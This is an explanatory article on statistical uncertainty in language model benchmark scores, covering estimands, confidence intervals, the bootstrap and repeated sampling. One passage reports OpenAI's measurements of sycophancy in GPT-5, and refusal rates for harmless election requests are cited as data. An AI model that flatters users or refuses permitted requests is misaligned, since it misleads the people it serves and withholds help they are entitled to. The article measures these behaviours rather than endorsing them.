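# Sample Averages in Language Model Evaluation: Measuring, Comparing and Selecting Models

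## What a benchmark average measures

In a language model evaluation, someone gives a model a set of questions or tasks, scores the answers and reduces the scores to a number, nearly always an average. The share of exam questions a model answers correctly is an average, and so is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Developers consult these averages when comparing models and before a release. In automated evaluations, software (often another language model) grades the answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, calls these evaluations "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare what AI can do.

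A benchmark average is easier to compute than to interpret. A score of 70% can describe how a model performs on the particular questions in the test, how it performs on all questions of that kind, of which the test contains a few hundred, or how it behaves with its users. The uncertainty around the 70% is different in each case.

### From questions to a number

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. An *item* is one test question, task or prompt, and a *benchmark* is a published set of items with a rule for scoring them. The *score* is the number one answer receives, usually 1 for correct and 0 otherwise. The *sample average* is the mean score over the items the evaluator ran. With 0/1 scores, this is the proportion correct, which most people call accuracy.

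An evaluation presents each item to the model in a prompt and scores the model's answer. The prompt is all the text the model receives. It includes the item, perhaps some instructions about the form of the answer, and often a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking at random among likely continuations, so it can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

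In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a clean example of a capability test. They took the 100 newest public problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, and asked 16 models to solve them in Python, five times under each of two prompts. They submitted every program to the site's judge. An accepted program scored 1, and a wrong answer, a program that ran too slowly or a reply with no code scored 0. They dropped one problem because one model's requests for it had come back empty, which left 99.

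Tests of behaviour work the same way, except that a 1 may record an undesirable response. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic gives refusal rates for 300 harmless requests about elections. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, refused 0.67% of them on claude.ai, the equivalent of two prompts in 300, with a margin of ±0.93 points. Without the site's system prompt, it refused none. The table also lists a rate of 0.17% for Claude Opus 5. One refusal in 300 answers would be 0.33%, and one in 600 would be 0.17%, so Anthropic evidently collected more than one answer per prompt for that figure.

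Such a test measures a model together with its instructions, and the instructions can affect the score more than the choice of model. Anthropic also scored longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, 54% of Mythos 5's responses were appropriate, compared with 60% for its successor. That difference is well within the 14-point margin of error on each score. With the claude.ai system prompt, the successor's score rose to 94%.

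The average also depends on the scoring rule. When Claude Fable 5 declines certain requests, an older model can answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis encountered these fallback answers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and included them in the score. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both averages are correct. A customer who will use the product as sold needs the first, while someone studying the new model's own performance needs the second.

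### Population, sample and estimand

The terms for describing what an average estimates come from survey sampling. A *population* is the whole collection that someone wants to know about, a *sample* is the part of it that they have looked at, and the *estimand* is the quantity that the sample average is meant to estimate. If a pollster asks 1,000 voters whether they back a candidate, the population is the electorate, the sample is those 1,000 voters, and the estimand is the share of the whole electorate that backs the candidate.

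Polling another 1,000 voters would give a slightly different average. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the averages the pollster would get by repeating the sampling many times. It is roughly how far an average typically falls from the true value. A *95% confidence interval* is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With a large sample, it usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% describes the procedure rather than the interval.

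Both definitions involve repeating the sampling, which for a language model could mean either collecting new answers to the same questions or drawing new questions. *Answer noise* is the variation in the average from a model answering the same question differently each time, and *question noise* is the variation from which questions were drawn. The standard error always includes answer noise, but it includes question noise only if the estimand covers more than the questions on the list.

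Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, argue that evaluators should specify the estimand first, as clinical trial guidelines already require. An estimand consists of a population, a way of acquiring and handling the data, a metric for each element, and a method of aggregation. Vals AI's two sets of scores differ in the metric. Binette and Reiter also require that, if flaws in the data make an evaluation estimate something other than the intended quantity, the evaluator name what it actually estimates as the estimand instead of mentioning the flaw as a caveat.

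### Three estimands for one percentage

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines two of the possible estimands. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model answers each of the n items correctly, benchmark accuracy is their mean. *Generalised accuracy* is the model's expected score over all potential items like those in the benchmark, which is the mean of the same kind of probability over that whole population. The sample average is the natural estimate of both, so a reader can't tell from a percentage alone which one its author meant.

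The third estimand is a *behaviour rate*, the probability that a model shows a given behaviour on a prompt drawn from a stated population. When that population is the prompts people type, this is the behaviour rate in real use.

A model that always gets 140 of 200 questions right and always fails the other 60 scores 70% on every run, so the standard error of its accuracy on those questions is zero. But if the 200 questions were drawn at random from a very large pool, the same 70% score can also be used to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool. That estimate has sampling error, because a different draw might have included 134 questions the model can solve, or 147. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

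Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the same extreme, using a benchmark where half the problems are always solved and half never are. An interval built for randomly drawn problems then has nonzero width, even though the quantity it estimates has, in Ye's words, "no sampling noise at all". Real benchmarks come fairly close to this. In the LeetCode data, an average of 79.7% of problems across the 16 models had the same result on all five runs.

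In the same data, five runs on each of 99 problems give 495 scores. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval computed as if these scores came from 495 separate problems was typically about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, because repeated runs add no new problems. For a claim about the 99 problems themselves, it was about twice as wide as it should be, because the calculation treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

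Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A difference is *significant* when it is larger than chance would readily produce. The usual interval, computed from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried more elaborate statistical models, which narrow the interval for generalised accuracy but require further assumptions.

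For example, suppose a second model always solves 134 of the 200 questions above, 130 that the first model also solves and 4 that it fails. The first model is then certainly 3 points better on this benchmark. The evidence that it is also better on the pool comes from the 14 questions that only one model solves, 10 by the first and 4 by the second. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so anyone choosing a model to answer new questions should treat the result as weak evidence of a general difference.

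For behaviour, the gap between the test and the thing of interest can be even wider. OpenAI measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, in two ways for GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the older GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the relative improvement carried over fairly well. But OpenAI had chosen messages that could draw out a bad response, so 0.052 does not estimate how often an ordinary user encounters sycophancy. Live traffic has a statistical advantage over nearly every benchmark because it is an existing population, which a company can sample at random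 from its logs.

### Whether benchmark items are a sample

The 3.2 points in the worked example depend on the assumption that the 200 questions were drawn at random from a pool. Very few benchmarks are built that way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of these, 43.3% included new items written by hand and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks (many did both). Only 17.1% relied at least in part on random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% used no other method. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

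Benchmark items reflect the choices of the people who select them. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems is a poor guide to how it would handle the same mathematics with large numbers. Question writers also can't easily control how hard a set will be for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

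One can object that such cases have a worse problem than bad sampling, because nobody has defined the population. Binette and Reiter make this point with a benchmark called Format-Following, which checks whether a model keeps to a required layout. Only the dataset defines the scope of the task. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and Mistral 7b on 80%, but on the hard questions Llama succeeded on 36% and Mistral on 45%. Llama therefore leads overall if hard questions make up less than about 47% of the mix, and trails if they make up more. The phrase "following formatting instructions" doesn't specify the mix, so it doesn't determine which model is better at the task. Binette and Reiter quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who warned in 2023 that results from a benchmark built "catch-as-catch-can" are hard to generalise.

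Their remedy is to define the population first, for instance as a probability distribution over prompts generated from a set of templates, and then draw items from it. This is the best approach where it is possible, but it suits tests of formatting instructions better than tests of graduate chemistry, where someone still has to think of the questions.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues for treating handmade items as a sample anyway, by supposing that they were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets an analyst use the ordinary statistics of experiments to estimate the underlying skill, rather than just performance on the specific questions. Hardly anyone who reads a score on HumanEval, a popular test of Python programming, cares about its 164 particular problems. Readers will generalise from the score whatever the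 evaluator intended. If they generalise from the model that scored 140 out of 200 using a standard error of zero, they will be far too confident.

Benchmarks are usually not built the way the supposition describes, as the word "hypothetical" implies. A more modest version, which is easier to defend, takes the population to be the questions that the same people would have produced by the same procedure on another occasion. The standard error then measures how far the average would move if they built the benchmark again, which is worth knowing even for a handmade test. This is still an approximation, because the average will vary less than under random drawing if authors deliberately spread their items over topics, and more if they write questions in related batches. The interval also does not account for bias in the procedure, since another 200 problems from the calculator-free contest would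 have easy arithmetic too.

Some evaluators now state the assumption. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives its 95% intervals on the assumption that its 225 vignettes are a representative sample of a broader domain. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on the site, which they describe as a census of one window of time, and they call applying their results more widely an idealisation. They report one interval for the fixed 99 problems and another for new problems, so that a reader who rejects the idealisation can use the first.

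### When only the listed items matter

Sometimes the questions in a benchmark are the only ones of interest. If a mathematician lists 20 open problems and a model proves 6 of them, a confidence interval around 30% would have to describe a wider pool of similar open problems, but the people who care about the list care about these 20. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't matter either, because a proof is valid even if the model finds it only once in a hundred attempts.

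Ye gives more everyday cases: reporting performance on a published benchmark as such, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. In each case, a repeat evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems don't add to the sampling noise. Whether to treat the problems as fixed or as a sample from a population depends on the claim being made, and researchers can use a fixed list to support either a claim about those problems or a more general one. Researchers who ask whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) narrows the range of problems that a model can solve typically run their models on a few fixed benchmarks, but Ye notes that such a question is usually about the population.

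## The uncertainty of one model's average

Suppose model A answers 500 questions, once each, and gets 380 right, for a sample average of 76%. The analysis is simplest when the questions are unrelated to one another and drawn at random from a large population, and the aim is to estimate A's generalised accuracy. The interval around 76% then depends only on the two counts, 380 and 500. Most evaluators compute it from the central limit theorem, which works well for 500 questions like these but can fail badly for 20.

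### The standard error

The scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ have average s̄, and scores over the whole population have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over repeated samples of n items, the sample averages would have mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. By the central limit theorem, their distribution approaches the bell-shaped normal curve as n grows, whatever the distribution of the individual scores.

The theorem requires independent draws from one distribution with a finite σ. Scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite σ, so independence is usually the condition to worry about in evaluations. The theorem also describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of items needed for a good approximation.

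Nobody knows σ in advance, so the evaluator estimates it from the scores. The standard error of the average is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

and since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the usual 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

For 0/1 scores there is a shorter form. Both 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the mean of the squared scores is just s̄, and the variance is s̄ − s̄², or s̄(1 − s̄). This gives

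SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

if one ignores the difference between n and n − 1, which at 500 items changes the standard error by a tenth of a percent. For model A it is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.0191, or 1.9 percentage points. The interval is 76% ± 3.7 points, from 72.3% to 79.7%.

Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. With 2,000 questions and the same average of 76%, model A's interval would run from 74.1% to 77.9%. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 7,000 questions.

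The short form gives too large a standard error when scores are fractional. A reading test, for example, might score each answer by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the overlap between the model's words and the reference answer. The square of a fraction is smaller than the fraction, so these scores vary less than s̄(1 − s̄) implies. Suppose half of 400 answers score 0.6 and half score 0.9. Every score is 0.15 from the average, and the general formula gives a standard error of 0.75 points, while the short form gives 2.2. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. The general formula is right for both fractional and 0-or-1 scores, and he notes that the evaluation framework Inspect already uses it.

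### Where the usual interval breaks down

If a model gets 20 of 20 questions right, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. But 20 correct answers don't show that the model never makes mistakes. With 19 of 20 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, which extends above the maximum possible score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem), show both faults in real results from a 20-question test. The test comes from LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, and requires a model to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual intervals have zero width, and others extend past the possible range.

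These are examples of a more general problem, which is that the formula estimates the spread of the scores from the same average whose uncertainty it is supposed to measure. For a good model, a lucky sample makes the score too high and the standard error too small, so the interval narrows as the overestimate grows.

### Three intervals for 0/1 scores

The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true accuracy instead of from the observed average. It contains every accuracy θ for which

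|s̄ − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. If x is the number of correct answers, its two solutions are

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

For 20 of 20, the lower limit simplifies to 20 / (20 + 3.84), or about 84%. If the true accuracy were 83.9%, the standard error on 20 items would be 8.2 points, and a perfect score would be 1.96 standard errors above that accuracy, which is about the largest distance the interval allows.

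The Wilson interval is quick to compute and never extends past 0% or 100%. Its centre is about the accuracy the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a shortcut based on this, which adds two correct and two incorrect answers and then applies the usual formula. The *Agresti–Coull interval* is easy to remember, but for 20 correct answers out of 20 it runs from 81% to 103%.

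The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) does without the normal curve and uses exact binomial probabilities, the same ones that govern coin tosses. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which x or more correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from x to n

The upper limit is the accuracy at which x or fewer would have that probability. With 20 of 20, the equation for the lower limit is θ²⁰ = 0.025, so the lower limit is 83.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. In general, software computes the limits as the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, where Beta distributions are a family on the range from 0 to 1. For independent items, this interval contains the true accuracy in at least 95% of samples, whatever the accuracy and the number of items. This guarantee makes the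 interval wider than it usually needs to be. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is required.

The third interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true accuracy before seeing any data, and updates it on the results to get a posterior. If the prior treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior after x right and n − x wrong answers is

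Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

and its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% *credible interval*. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean. The posterior also answers other questions directly. Model A, for instance, has a probability of about 69% of being more than 75% accurate.

The drawback of a Bayesian interval is that it requires choosing a prior. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight than the uniform prior on accuracies near 0 and 1. With 20 of 20 right, it gives a lower limit of 88%, compared with 84% under the uniform prior, and they suggest replacing that limit with the Clopper–Pearson value. With 500 items and a score of 76%, the choice of prior hardly changes the interval.

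| 95% interval | 380 of 500 right | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 72.3% to 79.7% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 72.1% to 79.5% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 72.0% to 79.7% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 72.1% to 79.5% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

### How often each interval contains the true accuracy

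The *coverage* of an interval method is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%, its nominal level. A simulation can measure coverage because whoever runs it sets the true accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of independent 0/1 scores at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They computed each kind of interval at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers. The usual intervals fell well short of their nominal levels in small samples. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 50% more often than it should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal levels at all four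 sizes.

Part of this result comes from the simulation's design. When all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all the possible numbers of correct answers, from none to all. With 3 items, half of the simulated models therefore score 0% or 100% and get an interval of zero width, which always misses. The share is 2 in 11 with 10 items and 2 in 101 with 100 items. So about 2 percentage points of the 7.5% of misses at 100 items come from scores of 0% or 100%, and the miss rate for a model of middling ability tested on 100 items is lower than 7.5%.

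The usual interval can also be unreliable at ordinary accuracies. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage exactly and found that it varies erratically with the true proportion and the number of items. With 100 items, the coverage is 95.2% if the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% if it is 0.107. At a true accuracy of 50%, the coverage is 95.1% with 17 items but 91.9% with 40, so more data can make the interval less reliable.

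The jumps occur because a count of correct answers can only be a whole number. In their most extreme example, the true proportion is 0.005, which would be the error rate of a model that gets 99.5% of questions right. Coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 items to 79.2% with 592. When the model gets exactly one question wrong, the interval for its error rate reaches just above 0.5% with 591 items but stops just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, and with 592 items all of their intervals miss the true rate.

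Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran a similar simulation for researchers who use language models to sort texts into categories. She tried sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true accuracies from 50% to 95%. With fewer than 50 items and a high accuracy, the usual interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all did much better. Wilson coverage can still be too low when the true accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues calculated that it drops to about 84% with 100 items and a true accuracy of 99.8%.

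### Why the bootstrap does not rescue small samples

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. A computer draws n scores at random from the n observed scores, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It averages the drawn scores, repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

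The bootstrap fails in the same case, even though it seems to need fewer assumptions than the central limit theorem. If all 20 observed scores are 1, every resample consists of 20 ones, and the interval again runs from 100% to 100%. When scores are 0 or 1, the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution whose success probability is the observed average. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is then √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), which is the standard error from the short formula. The bootstrap therefore also takes the spread from an average that may be wrong. Running more resamples reduces the random error from resampling but doesn't correct this mistake. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and still found coverage well below the nominal level.

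Anglin proposes adding one correct and one incorrect score to the data before resampling, a repair similar to Agresti and Coull's. In her simulations, this brought coverage to 95% or above at all the accuracies and sample sizes she presents. With 20 of 20 answers right, the repaired interval starts at about 86%. For a plain proportion, there is little reason to use the repair when the Wilson formula is available. It is more useful for measures that aren't simple averages and have no comparable formula, such as an F1 score computed once for a whole dataset.

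Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, because the central limit theorem gives the same answer with less work. He would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

### How many items are enough

Miller advises computing standard errors from the central limit theorem whenever the scores have finite variance and there are many questions, but he doesn't say how many. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of items and advise against it below "a few hundred", a phrase they chose to avoid suggesting a sharp threshold. They therefore disagree about small and medium-sized tests, where whether the method is suitable depends on the score as well as the number of items.

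For model A, which scored 76% on 500 items, the usual and Wilson intervals differ by about 0.2 points at each end, which is too little to base a decision on. With 76 of 100 items right, they differ by about a point. With 97 of 100 right, the usual interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3% and the Wilson interval from 91.5% to 99.0%. A company that required the lower limit to be above 93% would approve the model if it used the usual interval and reject it if it used the Wilson interval.

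Rates near zero cause the same problem even with larger samples. The Claude system card reports a refusal rate of 0.67% ± 0.93 points on 300 prompts, which implies an interval that starts below zero. If the figure comes from two refusals in 300 independent answers, the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 2.4%.

Statistics textbooks try to handle this by requiring at least 5 expected successes and 5 expected failures, or at least 10 of each. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can still be as low as 87.5% when the minimum is 5, and 92.6% when it is 10.

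Large benchmarks also yield small samples when evaluators report results by category. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than three. LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task. An evaluator could reasonably use the central limit theorem for the overall average but need another method for most of the category averages.

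For independent 0/1 scores, the simplest policy is to use the Wilson interval at every sample size. It agrees with the usual interval where that interval works, and requires no extra work. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, uses it for success rates based on as few as three attempts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior. They also tested the uniform prior on models whose accuracies were clustered, for instance around 83%. The credible intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem soon faded as the number of items grew.

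Miller's approach is more general than the Wilson formula, which assumes independent 0/1 scores. His formula also handles partial credit, and he extends it to related questions and to differences between models, though Bowyer and colleagues find that it under-covers there too when samples are small. Chandrahas (2026) offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for 0/1 scores and the bootstrap for continuous ones in *evalci*, a software library for analysing evaluations. But the bootstrap is least reliable in small samples, so it is poorly suited to small tests with partial credit. A cautious option for these tests is to put the average into the Wilson formula anyway. For a given average, 0/1 scores have the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, so the interval should be too wide rather than too narrow.

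The formulas also help in planning a test. Anglin gives the number of items needed for an Agresti–Coull interval of a chosen width. At a true accuracy of 80%, an interval of ±5 points requires 245 items, and one of ±2.5 points requires 983. At 95%, the figures are 93 and 314. An evaluator who doesn't know the accuracy beforehand should plan for the lower value, which requires more items.

### Reporting a standard error or an interval

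Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath the score, along with the number of questions, as is often done in other sciences. Model A's entry would be 76.0% (1.9%), n = 500. Anthropic, where Miller works, repeats this advice in its summary of his paper and explains that readers can get a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This format is compact in a table and suits readers who want to do further calculations.

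A standard error is easier to misread on a chart. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a bar extending one standard error each way contains the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. He found that when AI companies show error bars at all, they usually plot standard errors, often without a clear label. The evaluation organisation METR was the only one he found using labelled 95% intervals. For model A, a bar of one standard error each way runs from 74.1% to 77.9%. This is also the 95% interval for a model that scored 76% on 2,000 questions, so a reader who took an unlabelled bar for a 95% interval could think the test had four times as many questions as it did.

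NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends reporting either confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site Executive Gov. Under the conference checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. Confusing the two would be a serious mistake for model A, whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 43 points. The checklist accepts bars of one standard error if authors label them as such. Unless authors have verified that the errors follow a normal distribution, it advises describing a bar as two standard errors rather than as a 96% confidence interval. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error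 rates.

Labelled 95% intervals, which Arawjo recommends, are the better default for charts, and the table can include the standard error as well. In small tests, a standard error alone can't be turned into a sensible interval, since it is zero for a score of 20 of 20. The raw counts are therefore also worth printing, because a reader can compute any of the intervals above from "20 of 20" or "380 of 500".

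## Several answers to the same question

Model A's score of 76% comes from one answer to each of 500 questions. Its standard error of 1.9 points combines answer noise and question noise without showing how much comes from each. An evaluator planning a test needs to know this split because asking the same questions again reduces only the answer noise.

### Splitting the variance

Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular item correctly. This probability differs between items, and its mean over the population is μ. A single score s can differ from μ for two reasons:

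s − μ = (p − μ) + (s − p)

The first bracket is the effect of drawing an easy or a hard item, and the second is the luck of one answer. The variance of s is the average of the square of this sum. When an item's answers are repeated, their scores average out to p, so the product of the two brackets averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var(s) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Here E means the average over the population of items, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0/1 score that equals 1 with probability p. The first term on the right is question noise and the second is answer noise. If the evaluator collects K independent answers per item and averages them, the answer noise falls by a factor of K. The variance of the average over n items is then

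Var(s̄) = ( Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K ) / n

More items reduce both parts, while more answers per item reduce only the second. The formula also applies to behaviour rates. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it for a safety test in which every model gives eight responses to each of 200 prompts.

Separating answer noise from variation between questions takes two runs, because the variance of 0/1 scores in a single run is s̄(1 − s̄) whatever mixture of noise produced it. Two answers to the same question receive different scores with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one answer's score, so half the share of questions whose score changes estimates the answer noise. Suppose model A scores 76% on a second run too, but the result changes on 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%. The answer noise is then about 0.06 out of a total variance of 0.76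 × 0.24 = 0.182, or about a third. Even with unlimited answers to these questions, the standard error for generalised accuracy would fall only from 1.9 points to 1.6.

### How much repetition helps

Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that items of every difficulty are equally common. The variance of p is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one answer per question, the variance from answer noise is therefore twice the variance from question noise.

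| Answers per item | Variance of an item's score | Reduction | Standard error with 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 2.24 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.83 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1.58 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 1.49 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1.29 points |

A second answer to each question removes a third of the original variance, while the fifth and sixth together remove only another eighteenth. Asking 2,000 different questions once each requires as many answers as asking 500 questions four times each, and gives a standard error of 1.12 points, which is lower than any number of answers to the original 500 questions could achieve.

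New questions are therefore the better purchase if they are cheap. Often they aren't, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues choose the number of runs by minimising the variance for given costs of acquiring a problem and generating an answer. For a fixed budget, the best number is

K = √( (cost of an item / cost of an answer) × (answer noise / question noise) )

If a new question costs 50 times as much as an answer and difficulty is spread evenly, the best number of answers per question is √(50 × 2) = 10. If the evaluator already has a large stock of unused questions, one answer to each is best.

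Real models can have much less answer noise than in Miller's example. In the LeetCode data, most problems had the same result on all five runs, and question noise made up most of the variance. Zhou and colleagues express question noise's share of the variance as the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is Var(p) divided by the total variance. Repeating the test, even without limit, can reduce the variance by at most a fraction 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the standard error can fall by at most about 13%.

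### Counting answers as questions

As with the five LeetCode runs, K answers to each of n questions are not K × n independent observations. In Miller's example, 500 questions with four answers each give 2,000 scores. Treating these as independent in the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.12 points, but the correct figure is 1.58. As the number of answers per question grows, the mistaken figure approaches zero, while the correct one can't fall below 1.29.

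According to Zhou and colleagues, pooling the answers in this way understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. If the model's answers to a question always have the same result, ρ is 1 and the factor is K. If every question has the same success probability, ρ is 0 and pooling does not understate the variance.

The remedy is to average the K scores for each item, then apply the general standard error formula to the n averages. The short formula for 0/1 scores doesn't apply because the averages are usually fractions. The spread of the averages already includes the question noise and any answer noise that remains after averaging, so neither has to be estimated separately.

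For benchmark accuracy, only answer noise contributes to the standard error, which is √( mean of p(1 − p) / (nK) ). An evaluator can estimate p(1 − p) for each item as p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), where p̂ is the share of the item's K answers that are correct. This requires at least two answers per item.

### What the spread between runs measures

Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the averages as their error bar. Every run uses the same questions, so this standard deviation contains no question noise. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve, which plots the score on one benchmark during training, has the same limitation.

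*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on average over ten runs, with answer noise causing a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The usual standard error for one run at that accuracy is 2.2 points, and subtracting the variance due to answer noise leaves about 1.9 points of question noise. Averaging ten runs reduces the answer noise to 0.35 points, but the standard error for new problems of the same kind is still about 1.9 points. Using 0.35 points instead would understate the uncertainty more than fivefold.

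The 0.35 is correct for a claim about those 500 problems. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that, at the median spread they observed, a comparison needs about 9 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement. These run counts are based only on variation between runs, so they apply only to improvements on the same 500 problems.

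### Next-token probabilities and temperature

For some tests, the evaluator can remove answer noise without asking each question more than once. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before picking one. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model answer with its first token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct option as the score. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7, instead of 1 on 70% of runs and 0 on the rest. This is the average that unlimited answers would give, so in Miller's example it cuts the variance by the full two thirds. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before answering, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

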